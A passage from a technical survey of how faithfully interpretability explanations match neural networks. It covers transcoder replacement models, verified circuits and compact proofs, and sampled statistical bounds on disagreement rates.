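The replaceability tests have no such bound unless the network's components are invertible and each γᵢ exactly reverses αᵢ. Palumbo and colleagues describe a network that stores the same information in two places. Replacing either copy alone with a wrong value may have no effect, because the other still works. Both replacements pass the test separately, but together they can change the answer.

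All of these rates depend on what counts as the same state. If the order of the two variables in a clause matters, the first block's rate rises from nearly zero to 0.849. Palumbo and colleagues ignore the order because it makes no logical difference and has little effect on the second block.

Palumbo and colleagues' other example, a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, gives a less clear result. According to the explanation, the network represents the numbers as sines and cosines at five frequencies, uses trigonometric identities to combine them, and picks the best-fitting answer. When Palumbo and colleagues treated two intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the computation, they found no disagreements, which puts an upper limit of 0.000335 on the disagreement rate. When they compared values rounded to one decimal place, the second component disagreed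 on every input. They acknowledge that the first definition limits how well the test can validate internal behaviour.

An approximate simulation relation would handle this case better because it measures distance. Rounding separates 0.649 from 0.651 but treats 0.651 and 0.749 as equal. A disagreement rate of 1 after rounding could mean that every value is slightly off or that the explanation is completely wrong. A precision ε would distinguish the two.

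### Replacement models for large language models

No comparable three-component explanation exists for large language models. The nearest equivalent is a replacement model, in which readable features replace part of every layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such models at Anthropic for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They left attention unchanged and replaced the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each position separately, with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

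On the original model's activations, the largest transcoders had an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. When the replacement for the research model ran by itself, its most likely token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Part of the loss in accuracy occurs because the features were learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model they receive activations that already contain errors from earlier layers.

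To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues record each reconstruction error and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The resulting local replacement model reproduces every activation and output exactly. In the terms used here, it has ε = 0, but only for that prompt and without interventions. The added constants guarantee this regardless of which features are used.

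Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same small change in both models, with attention frozen, and comparing its effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies then "compound significantly over layers". The direction of the effects drifted gradually, but their size could become badly wrong, and more so with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the normalisation factors are frozen and can't adjust when the activations change.

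Shortening the chain also limits accumulation. With ordinary transcoders, which each cover one layer, a feature that persists through the network appears again at every layer. A single cross-layer feature can replace the whole sequence. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. On another prompt, the two kinds accounted for similar shares of the important inputs to individual features, 0.80 and 0.78. But 0.61 of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.37 with the per-layer ones. However, if the original model really does rebuild a feature at every layer, the cross-layer version misrepresents how the model works.

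*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) separates the sources of error by evaluating MLP replacements in three ways. The single-layer test replaces only one MLP. The clean-input test replaces all of them but gives each replacement the original model's activations as input. The error-propagating test also replaces all of them, but each replacement's input includes the errors from earlier ones. Perfectly faithful replacements would score about the same on all three tests, so a drop from the second to the third indicates how much damage comes from earlier errors changing the inputs to later replacements.

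*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaces both attention and MLPs, whereas Ameisen and colleagues replaced only MLPs. For every replaced module, the average size of the error is less than 0.3 times the average size of the output. These figures can't be used as e in a worst-case bound because they are averages over sampled positions. They also describe each module separately, so they don't show how errors accumulate when the replacements are used together.

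Experiments on image models do test the combination. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier stayed close to its original accuracy when transcoders replaced only late layers, but got worse when they replaced all layers at all positions. This fits the formula, since early errors pass through more layers, although the paper also cites the difficulty of replacing what the early layers do. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs in an image generator, where errors can compound over 16 layers and four denoising steps. On 512 test prompts, the images differed numerically from the originals but were qualitatively the same.

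## Bounds proved for every input

A worst-case error bound holds for every input in a set, whereas tests on sample prompts, like those of the replacement models, cannot show what happens on untried prompts. Verification software can prove such a bound by working through the network's arithmetic, without any interpretation of its parts. A researcher can also use an explanation of the network to shorten the proof, which then also tests the explanation.

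### Reachability analysis

The reachable set of a network is the set of all outputs it can produce from a given set of inputs. Finding it exactly usually takes too much computation, so reachability analysis computes a simpler set that is certain to contain it.

The two-unit network from earlier, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), has outputs from 0 to 1 when x is between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their difference between −1 and 2. This interval contains every actual output, but it is three times as wide as the true range because the calculation does not account for both units having the same input x.

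A zonotope tracks how quantities depend on each other by writing each one as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that range from −1 to 1. For x between 1 and 2, x = 1.5 + 0.5α. The two units are then 1.5 + 0.5α and 0.5 + 0.5α, and their difference is exactly 1. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit is off and y = x. Splitting the inputs at 1 therefore gives the exact answer here. In a larger network, every unit that might switch on or off can double the number of cases, so verifiers split only where a coarse answer is inconclusive.

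If the computed set contains no forbidden output, the network never produces one. A forbidden output in the set may be a false alarm, as with other coarse descriptions.

### Bounding the gap between two networks

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, used reachability analysis to compute how closely the outputs of two networks agree. They merge the networks into one that runs both on the same input. They pad the shorter network with layers that copy their input unchanged, then add a final layer that subtracts one output from the other. The merged network therefore outputs the difference between the two original outputs, and the largest difference in its reachable set is the precision ε. If the software can only compute a larger set that contains the reachable set, the result is an upper bound on ε. Xiang and Shao treat a full forward pass as one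 transition and observe only the output, so their relation does not compare the networks' internal steps.

Xiang and Shao tested the method on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. For 27 of these networks, they made stand-ins with two hidden layers of ten units. They then widened the forbidden region by ε, as Girard and Pappas had done for linear systems, and checked one safety property on each stand-in.

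Checking the stand-ins proved 18 of the 27 networks safe. The other nine checks were inconclusive, and verifying those original networks directly showed that six were safe and three were not. Among the 24 safe networks, the stand-in check succeeded for all 18 with ε of 0.0254 or less and was inconclusive for all six with ε of 0.0369 or more.

Checking a stand-in took at most 1.3 seconds, compared with up to 504 seconds for an original. But the nine inconclusive networks account for about 1,790 of the 2,240 seconds that all the originals took, so checking the stand-ins first and then those nine originals saves only about a fifth of the time. The published times also appear to leave out the calculation of ε, which requires analysing a merged network larger than the original. That calculation is more worthwhile if one ε can be used for many properties.

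Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, shrinks a network by merging similar neurons instead of training a new network. Suppose two neurons always carry the same value v. One neuron in the next layer receives them with weights 1 and 3, and another with weights 2 and 2, so both get a total input of 4v. If these two also have the same bias and activation function, their values are always equal too, so a single neuron can replace each pair, with a weight of 4 between them. Prabhakar calls a grouping of neurons a bisimulation if all neurons in the same group share a bias and an activation function and receive the same total weight from each group in the previous layer. Merging each group produces a network with exactly the same outputs as the original, and Prabhakar gives an algorithm that finds the smallest such network.

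Many networks have too few such neurons to shrink much. A δ-bisimulation therefore allows the biases and total weights within a group to differ by up to δ. With δ = 0.2, two neurons that receive the same input with weights 0.8 and 1.0 can merge, and the merged neuron may take either weight. The best grouping is no longer unique. If a third neuron has weight 1.2, the neuron with weight 1.0 can merge with either of the others but not with both.

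Prabhakar also bounds the resulting deviation. For activation functions that never magnify a difference, such as ReLU, let a be the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest weight. After k layers, the reduced network is within

b((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1)

of the original, where b is proportional to δ and also depends on how large the activations can get. (The printed theorem has 2/a in place of 2a, but the recursion in its proof gives this form.) This is the earlier Lipschitz formula with 2a as the constant, and it grows just as fast. With 50 neurons per layer and weights up to 0.1, a is 5, and after six layers the bound is about 111,000 times b. Prabhakar reports no experiments, so how far real deviations fall below the bound is unknown.

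Both methods compare a network with a smaller network, which is not necessarily interpretable. A network with 20 hidden units is easier to verify than one with 300, but its weights explain no better why the aircraft should turn.

The merging construction would also work if the second network were an explanation written with ReLU units, which can express comparisons and logic. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) equals 1 exactly when they differ. The last layer could also subtract the explanation's state from a linear function of the network's activations, to check internal states. The obstacle is that verifiers can only handle networks of limited size.

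### Circuits with proved agreement

A circuit is closer to an explanation than a compressed network is, because it is part of the original. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* merges a network with one of its own circuits and lets a verifier bound the gap between their outputs. It offers three kinds of guarantee:

- **Input robustness.** For every input within a set radius of some example images, the circuit's output is within ε of the network's, with everything outside the circuit fixed at a constant such as zero.
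- **Patching robustness.** On the example images themselves, the outputs stay within ε when the parts outside the circuit take any values that the network could give them on any input in a chosen region.
- **Minimality.** The circuit contains nothing superfluous, in one of four senses of increasing strength.

The weakest sense of minimality requires only that the circuit contain some component whose removal breaks the guarantee. The second, stronger sense requires this of every component, but a circuit can satisfy it and still contain unnecessary components. Suppose a network's output is x₂, and a circuit computes it as the exclusive-or of x₂, x₁ and x₁ again. Removing any one of the three components gives a wrong answer, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves the right one. The third sense excludes such circuits by requiring that removing any set of components break the guarantee. The fourth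 requires that no smaller circuit of any kind meet the guarantee.

The main algorithm starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. A component stays out if the verifier can still prove the guarantee without it. The standard method removes components the same way, but checks only that the outputs agree on the example images. The main experiments used three examples per circuit. The next table gives averages for input robustness. The components are neurons in the digit network and filters (units that scan an image for one pattern) in the others.

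| Task | Components | Circuit size, standard | Circuit size, proved | Standard circuits that met the guarantee | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

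The standard method took less than half a second per circuit. The proved circuits always meet the guarantee, but they have a few more components and take much more computing time to find. Results for patching robustness were similar. Between 33% and 63% of circuits found with a fixed replacement value, either zero or the average activation, were robust to the full range of replacements.

The tolerance in these experiments is generous. For digits and objects, ε is 2 points in the score of the correct class, which can change that class's odds against any other by a factor of seven. For traffic signs it is 5 points, a factor of about 150. The circuit and the network can therefore predict different classes and still satisfy the guarantee. In another test on digits, the circuit had to preserve at least half of the winning class's original lead over the runner-up. The standard method did much better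 on this test, with 73% of its circuits passing, and they averaged 5.2 neurons compared with 12.0 for the proved circuits.

The size of the neighbourhood matters even more. The digit results above allow each pixel to change by 0.01. When the allowance rose to 0.05, none of the standard circuits passed, and the proved circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons. A guarantee over a wider set of inputs may thus require a circuit almost as large as the full model, as Somani found when an exact bracket circuit kept all 144 attention heads.

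A single pass of the algorithm reaches the third sense of minimality under a demanding condition, namely that adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. The paper proves that this condition holds if the circuit is robust to inputs and patches together, the patching region includes the input region, and any activations that components can have on separate inputs can also occur together on one input. The two-unit network does not meet the last requirement, because its first unit is 0.5 at x = 0.5 and its second is 1 at x = 2, but no single x produces both values.

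### Proofs about attention heads

Attention makes these bounds harder to prove because it multiplies activations together. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove narrower statements about single heads rather than trying to bound the gap between a language model and a complete explanation. For instance, they prove that the position a head attends to most stays the same throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

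They extend zonotopes by allowing products of the shared unknowns, so the multiplication inside an attention head adds no error of its own, and by allowing constraints, such as that a head's attention weights sum to 1. Suppose the analysis shows that the weights on three positions lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. But the weights must sum to 1, and the first and third take up at least 0.7, so the second is at most 0.3 and the first is always the largest by at least 0.2.

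Zhang and colleagues applied this to two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that earlier research had described as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its previous occurrence. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, head 10 behaved as described every time and head 1 did so on 36. They then let every number in the tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) vary by up to 0.0005. Head 10's most-attended position provably stayed the same on all 60 prompts, and head 1's on only one. At 0.001, head 10 still passed on 95% of prompts, and at 0.002 both heads failed on all of them.

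This separates two heads that had the same published label, but the neighbourhoods are tiny. Their radius, between 0.001 and 0.002, is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest change of a token. They contain no other text, so the proof covers only the original prompt and inputs that no user could type. Zhang and colleagues also tried a set built around five paraphrases of a sentence, which contains other real sentences and spreads up to 3,500 times as far. With this set, they found differences between two first-layer heads in BERT-tiny, a much smaller model, that had not shown up in the small neighbourhoods.

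Beyond the first layer, the published rates are not fully proved. The method approximates the earlier layers by a linear function and adds a margin for the approximation error. A closed-form margin exists, but the experiments use a tighter one estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Searches for a counterexample over 450 combinations of input and radius found none, which is good evidence, but the bound still depends partly on sampling. Even with the tighter margin, the method certifies far fewer cases than seem to hold. In the second layer of GPT-2 small, it certified 47.9% of cases, while the search failed to break 78.1%. In GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the figures were 41.1% and 90.9%, and each sample took about 45 minutes.

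The multiplication inside attention heads is also why Somani rebuilt the model before verifying the quote-closing circuit. Encoding it directly produces nonlinear formulas that solvers cannot handle at GPT-2's width. Once a short program selects the positions a head attends to, that selection is fixed for any given prompt, and the rest of the circuit reduces to arithmetic on exact fractions. Checking all 1,280 quote-closing prompts then took 67 seconds. Removing the normalisation steps had raised the model's prediction loss only slightly, from 3.197 to 3.206.

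It also made a robustness proof simple. The circuit chooses between two tokens by comparing weighted sums of its final activations. If every activation shifts by at most r, the gap between the two sums shrinks by at most r times the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. Dividing the gap by that total gives the largest shift the choice can withstand. The smallest such value over the 1,280 prompts was 0.015.

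Before the programs replaced two of its attention heads, however, the model also had another way to close quotes, which the verified circuit does not describe. When Somani switched off those two heads, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

### Hardness and current scale

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for networks of ReLU units, deciding whether any input in a set leads to a forbidden output is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, every exact method takes impractically long on some networks. Finding the smallest circuit also requires a search over subsets of the network's components. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* turns this search into the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-complete, although modern solvers can often solve it in practice. The paper also cites Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), on the complexity of circuit discovery, among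 its evidence that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable to compute.

Hardness results concern the worst-case networks, and verifiers do better on many others. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting and handles image models with around a million parameters. The paper still lists transformers among the major open challenges. The practical limit is lower for circuits, because each attempt to remove a component requires a new verification query. Even on the digit network in the table, which has about 10,000 parameters, about 1% of the final checks timed out.

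### Using the explanation to shorten the proof

General verifiers don't use anything a researcher has learned about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether that knowledge makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models differ only in their random seeds, and on average they are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

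The explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, almost regardless of the other numbers. The order of the numbers and the direct path that carries the last number around the head have little effect.

A proof in this study consists of a general theorem and a calculation. The theorem says that for any weights whatever, a certain procedure returns a number no higher than the model's true accuracy. Running the procedure on one model's weights then gives a guaranteed accuracy for that model. Gross and colleagues take the number of arithmetic operations in that run as the length of the proof. Here are some of their 102 strategies:

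| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without a trick for adding bounds | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude approximation of the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.000003 |

The cubic proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions. For the input 5, 9, 40, 12, suppose the model is right on every sequence that has 40 as its maximum, ends in 12 and contains at most one other number, either 5 or 9. It must then also be right on the original input, which contains both. The proof therefore needs to consider only combinations of three numbers, however long the sequences are. There are about 64³ of these combinations, and the proof is named after the exponent.

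A sub-cubic proof must avoid going through all the triples. Since small numbers receive little attention, the sub-cubic proofs treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assume the model copies the most harmful member. They also bound the direct path separately from the head, assuming the worst last number for every possible maximum.

Gross and colleagues use the term pessimal ablation for replacing the parts of a network that an explanation leaves out with whatever values do the most damage. In an ordinary ablation, a researcher replaces those parts with zeros or averages and checks whether the behaviour survives. Suppose the explained part of the model favours the right answer by 3 points, and an unexplained part can shift that lead by up to 2 points either way. The right answer still wins by at least 1 point, so the proof can count that input as correct. With two such parts,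 the right answer could lose by 1 point, so the proof has to count the input as wrong, even if the two parts never both reduce the lead by the full 2 points at once.

Some of this loss is avoidable. Let one part of the score be y and another −y, where y is 0 or 10. Their sum is always 0, but taking the minimum of each part separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, because it treats y as 0 in one part and 10 in the other. Moving the average effect of y from one part into the other before taking minima removes the error. This is the trick in the table, and it raises the guarantee from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

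Because the explanation, read as a program, always outputs the maximum, these figures also bound how often the network and the explanation disagree. The cubic proof shows that they differ on at most 4.7% of all possible inputs, on average over the 151 models. The proof uses no sampling, so the confidence error β is zero. However, it does not provide an ε that holds for each input, and it bounds the accuracy of the final answers without certifying the steps that lead to them. Brute force gives the best guarantee, and it does not use an explanation.

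A guarantee therefore supports an explanation when its proof is short and its bound is tight. The cubic proof keeps most of the accuracy with about four million times fewer operations than brute force, which would be hard to achieve if the head did not work roughly as described. Gross and colleagues also found that among sub-cubic proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was higher for models that fit the explanation better. One simplification treats attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention scores were more strongly dominated by this pattern, but this accounted for only 41% of the variation for the strategy with the clearest trend.

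### Small errors that add up to an empty bound

The last row of the table guarantees only about 57 correct answers out of 16.8 million, although the models are almost always right. The simplification behind it leaves only small errors, but the guarantee is weak because we don't know how those errors combine.

Gross and colleagues trace one case of this in detail. A product of four matrices determines the model's attention from each number to every other number. One simple pattern in this product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so approximating the finished product by that pattern alone introduces little error. But multiplying the matrices out is one of the computation-heavy steps a short proof should avoid. If the proof instead simplifies each matrix first and assumes that the resulting errors combine in the worst possible way, its error bound is orders of magnitude larger than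 the true error, and the accuracy guarantee becomes trivial.

The gap is so large because a worst-case bound has to cover the case where all errors have the same sign. If an error is the sum of 1,000 terms, each 0.01 in size, that case gives 10, while random signs typically give about 0.3, roughly 32 times less. If the result passes through two more steps of the same kind, the ratio grows by another factor of 32 at each step, so the worst case ends up more than 30,000 times the typical error. Ruling out the worst case would require proving that the signs don't all agree, and the obvious way to prove that is to run the full computation.

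The paper calls these compounding structureless errors. "Structureless" means that the leftover parts follow no pattern anyone can describe. If they did, the explanation could include the pattern and the proof could use it. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up across layers. If they are right, better interpretability research would not remove the problem, and it should get worse in networks deeper than their one-layer models.

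Later work has not overcome this in large models. Gross and colleagues checked their method on another 604 models that find the maximum of lists of other lengths. In 2025 Wu, Jaburi, Gross and others studied small networks that learn the operations of mathematical groups. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both compact proofs and provable circuit discovery still worked only on small models as of August 2026. The original study leaves out MLPs and normalisation, which ordinary language models have. Gross and colleagues also found no way to bound the copying step with little compute, even in their own models, because they knew what the step did but not how the weights did it.

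### Estimating the average instead of proving the worst case

Gross and colleagues suggest settling for "typical-case heuristic guarantees" instead of worst-case ones. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, which funded their study. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set it out in 2022 in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. This kind of estimate assumes that quantities are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, and is then revised.

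If the signs in the sum of 1,000 terms are presumed independent, the error has a standard deviation of about 0.32. When the explained part of the network favours the right answer by 1 point, as on a typical input, the estimated chance that the error overturns it is about 0.0008. A worst-case proof has to allow for an error of 10, so it counts every such input as a possible failure. The estimate also doesn't deteriorate over several steps the way a worst-case bound does, because it depends on the typical error rather than the largest possible one.

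Like a proof, such an estimate is derived from the network's weights and an account of how they work. It does not depend on observing failures in test runs, so in principle it can quantify failures too rare to appear in any sample of practical size.

Such an estimate lacks the certainty of a proved bound, because it can turn out to be too high or too low. If the 1,000 signs do line up on certain inputs, the figure of 0.0008 is too low, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. Someone searching for harmful inputs would be looking for exactly those cases. The estimate is also an average over a stated distribution of inputs, so it can support a claim about the disagreement rate p but not a precision ε that holds for every input. Gross and colleagues leave this approach to future work and give no such estimates for their own models, whose true accuracy could have been computed by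 brute force for comparison.

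## Bounds estimated from samples

The simplest way to estimate a disagreement rate is to run the network and the explanation on many random inputs and count how often they differ. The number of tests needed does not depend on the size of the network, so the method works for models far too large for any verifier. The resulting sampled bound has a small probability β of being wrong, called the confidence error, and applies only to the input distribution the researcher sampled.

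Sampling, like the heuristic estimates just described, can support a claim about an average gap or a disagreement rate p, but it cannot establish a maximum. If an explanation is completely wrong on one prompt in a trillion and exact on the rest, a million random tests would almost certainly miss the error.

### How many tests a claim needs

Hoeffding's inequality covers the average of independent scores between 0 and 1. For example, a test can score 1 if the network and the explanation disagree and 0 if they agree. To get a sample average within h of the true average, except with probability β, it is enough to run

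n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2h²)

tests. With h = 0.01 and β = 0.05, that is about 18,400. More confidence is cheap, since β = 0.001 takes about 38,000 tests. A narrower margin is expensive: h = 0.001 takes 1.8 million.

Hoeffding's bound allows for widely scattered scores, so it requires more tests than necessary when the two systems almost always agree. An exact calculation is better in that case. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Any p that makes this chance smaller than 0.05 can be ruled out with 95% confidence, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. Palumbo and colleagues found no disagreement about the clauses in 80,000 test formulas, which gives a limit of 0.000037. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's bound gives 0.0043 for the same tests, more than a hundred times as large.

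A rate of 0.000037 still allows about 37,000 disagreements in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion tests with no disagreements.

### Bounding most of the gaps

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, get closer to the worst case by bounding a percentile of the gap. Suppose a researcher measures the gap on 59 random inputs. The chance that all 59 fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 0.05. So with 95% confidence, at least 95% of inputs have a gap no larger than the largest of the 59. For the 99th percentile, they recommend 1,049 tests and the sixth-largest gap, which gives a tighter limit than the largest would. Such a claim has two tolerances, a gap and the share of inputs that may exceed it. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, it also works for gaps that have no upper limit.

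They tested three published circuits this way. The first, in GPT-2 small, predicts the indirect object, which is the name of the person who receives a gift, as in the earlier sentence about Juana and Kristi. The second, in the same model, completes a range of years with a later year. The third, in a small attention-only model, predicts the next undescribed parameter in the documentation of a Python function. On each prompt, they kept the circuit intact and replaced the activations outside it with those from a second random prompt. They measured the gap by the KL divergence between the network's output probabilities and the circuit's, which is zero when the two are equal and has no upper limit.

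| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 5.31 |
| Python parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 10.58 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 12.25 | 14.64 |

The last column is a lower bound on the true maximum, since more tests could raise it but never reduce it. The figures come from a million pairs, made by combining 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts. Because these pairs are not independent, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso count them as only 1,000 samples when they calculate their confidence.

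Many of the worst cases resembled each other. For indirect objects, many involved a romantic gift, such as a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that components outside a circuit may handle edge cases. For Python parameters, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file" even though it was not in the original prompt. The circuit for years did better. Its most likely token matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

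### Looking at the results early

These sample sizes assume that the researcher chooses n in advance and looks at the result once. In practice, people check the score as it comes in, stop when it looks convincing, and run extra tests where they expect failures. Each of these habits can invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Amir Asiaee, July 2026) adapts the statistics to allow for them.

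Asiaee first writes the claim as the expected value of a score between 0 and 1 over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. For interchange interventions, if each mismatch scores 1, this expected value is the disagreement rate, 1 − IIA.

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every test, and with probability at least 1 − β all of the intervals contain the true average. The researcher can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. One way to build such a sequence is to divide β among all possible sample sizes, giving size n a share of 6β/(π²n²) so that the shares add up to β. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval for each n. With this method, a half-width of 0.01 needs about 139,000 tests instead of 18,400.

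A second construction, based on betting, usually needs far fewer tests. To test the claim that the network and the explanation agree only 90% of the time, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on agreement at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. With the largest stake that Asiaee allows, each agreement multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05 and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.55. If the true rate is 90%, the money stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If it reaches 20, the researcher can therefore reject the claim with 95% confidence. This takes 62 tests if there are no disagreements. The full method tests every possible average in this way and keeps those it has not rejected.

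Asiaee's own betting strategy starts with a stake of zero, so it needs slightly more tests. When he compared a network with an unaltered copy of itself, the strategy needed 64 tests to establish at least 90% agreement, while the Hoeffding sequence needed 889. He also simulated a researcher who checked the interval after every ten tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a preset value. Over 500 runs, the 95% betting intervals contained the true average 96.6% of the time.

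### Searching for failures without biasing the score

Oversampling suspicious interventions finds failures sooner, but it also makes the explanation look worse than it is on the stated distribution. Asiaee corrects for this with weights. Suppose 1% of the interventions in the stated distribution are of a suspicious kind, and the explanation fails on all of these and no others, so the true disagreement rate is 0.01. If a researcher draws half the tests from the stated distribution and half from the suspicious interventions alone, 50.5% of all tests fail. The correction weights each test by its probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the actual sampling. For a suspicious intervention this weight is 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, which brings the weighted average back to the true rate of 0.01.

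Keeping a share of ordinary tests in the mixture stops any weight from becoming too large. In the example, no weight exceeds 2. The method changes only how often each intervention occurs and still draws inputs from their original distribution, so it would be no faster at finding a single input that fails under every intervention.

In Asiaee's experiments, the search brought little benefit. A sampler that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 tests to show that a poor abstraction agreed with the network less than 70% of the time. Ordinary random sampling needed a median of 88, although it was slower in three of the five matched runs. To show that a better abstraction agreed at least 90% of the time, the adaptive sampler needed 3,800 tests, compared with 1,217 for random sampling.

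Choosing among many candidates requires a further correction, because the best score is partly due to luck. The simplest correction is to divide β by the number of candidates. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, this raises the number of tests per head from 18,400 to about 43,300.

### Results for digits and for GPT-2

Asiaee's first experiment uses a network that classifies handwritten digits. The candidate abstractions are smaller networks that keep, for instance, 256 of the 512 units in the original's second hidden layer. Compressed networks like these are not human-readable explanations, so the experiment mainly tests the statistics. One abstraction keeps the units whose activations vary most, one keeps random units, one ("hard pruning") deletes units, and one ("soft") merges units using learned linear formulas. Each test takes two images, swaps each retained unit's value between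 them with a fixed probability, and compares the original network's predictions with the smaller network's.

| Abstraction (256 units) | Agreement, swap probability 0.5 | Agreement, swap probability 0.1 | Tests to establish 90% at 0.1, Hoeffding | Same, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most variable units | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Soft | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Random units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |
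| Hard pruning | 0.105 | not listed | never | never |

The swap probability matters more than the choice among the first three methods. The soft abstraction agrees with the network on 98% of tests when one value in ten is swapped, but on only 56% when half are.

Some differences between methods are also too small for the data to support. At a swap probability of 0.5, the Hoeffding intervals extend 0.046 either side of each estimate. This is narrow enough to separate the most variable units from the other methods at 256 units, but not to separate their score of 0.493 from the soft abstraction's 0.483 at 128 units. Asiaee also ran the soft abstraction and random units on the same tests at 256 units, and estimated a difference of 0.033. This is within the Hoeffding margin of 0.067, so it could be chance, but the betting margin from the same data is 0.016, which is small enough to support the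 difference.

The choice of score made no detectable difference at swap probabilities up to 0.2. At 0.5, one abstraction had a fidelity of 0.674 when scored by counting mismatched predictions and 0.578 when scored by a capped KL divergence, and the two intervals did not overlap.

In the second experiment, again on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, Asiaee runs the model on a corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's attention-head activations from the clean prompt. The score is the fraction of the model's original preference for the right name that this recovers, capped between 0 and 1. Five circuits of 3 to 13 heads had average scores from 0.959 to 0.972. After 2,000 tests, the Hoeffding margin was about 0.07, far too wide to rank them. The betting margin was about 0.005, still too wide to separate the circuits with 9, 11 and 13 heads. Even for the three-head circuit, 110 tests were enough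 to establish a recovery of at least 0.90. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

Circuits for the same task recover about 97% of the behaviour by one measure and diverge strongly from the model by another. Both results can be right, because Asiaee's score compares only the two names, while the KL divergence covers every token the model might produce. The replacement prompts in uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso can also have a different object and place, which the original dataset did not allow. Certification removes doubt about sampling error, but the researcher still has to defend the choice of score and interventions.

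### A proved model with an estimated match

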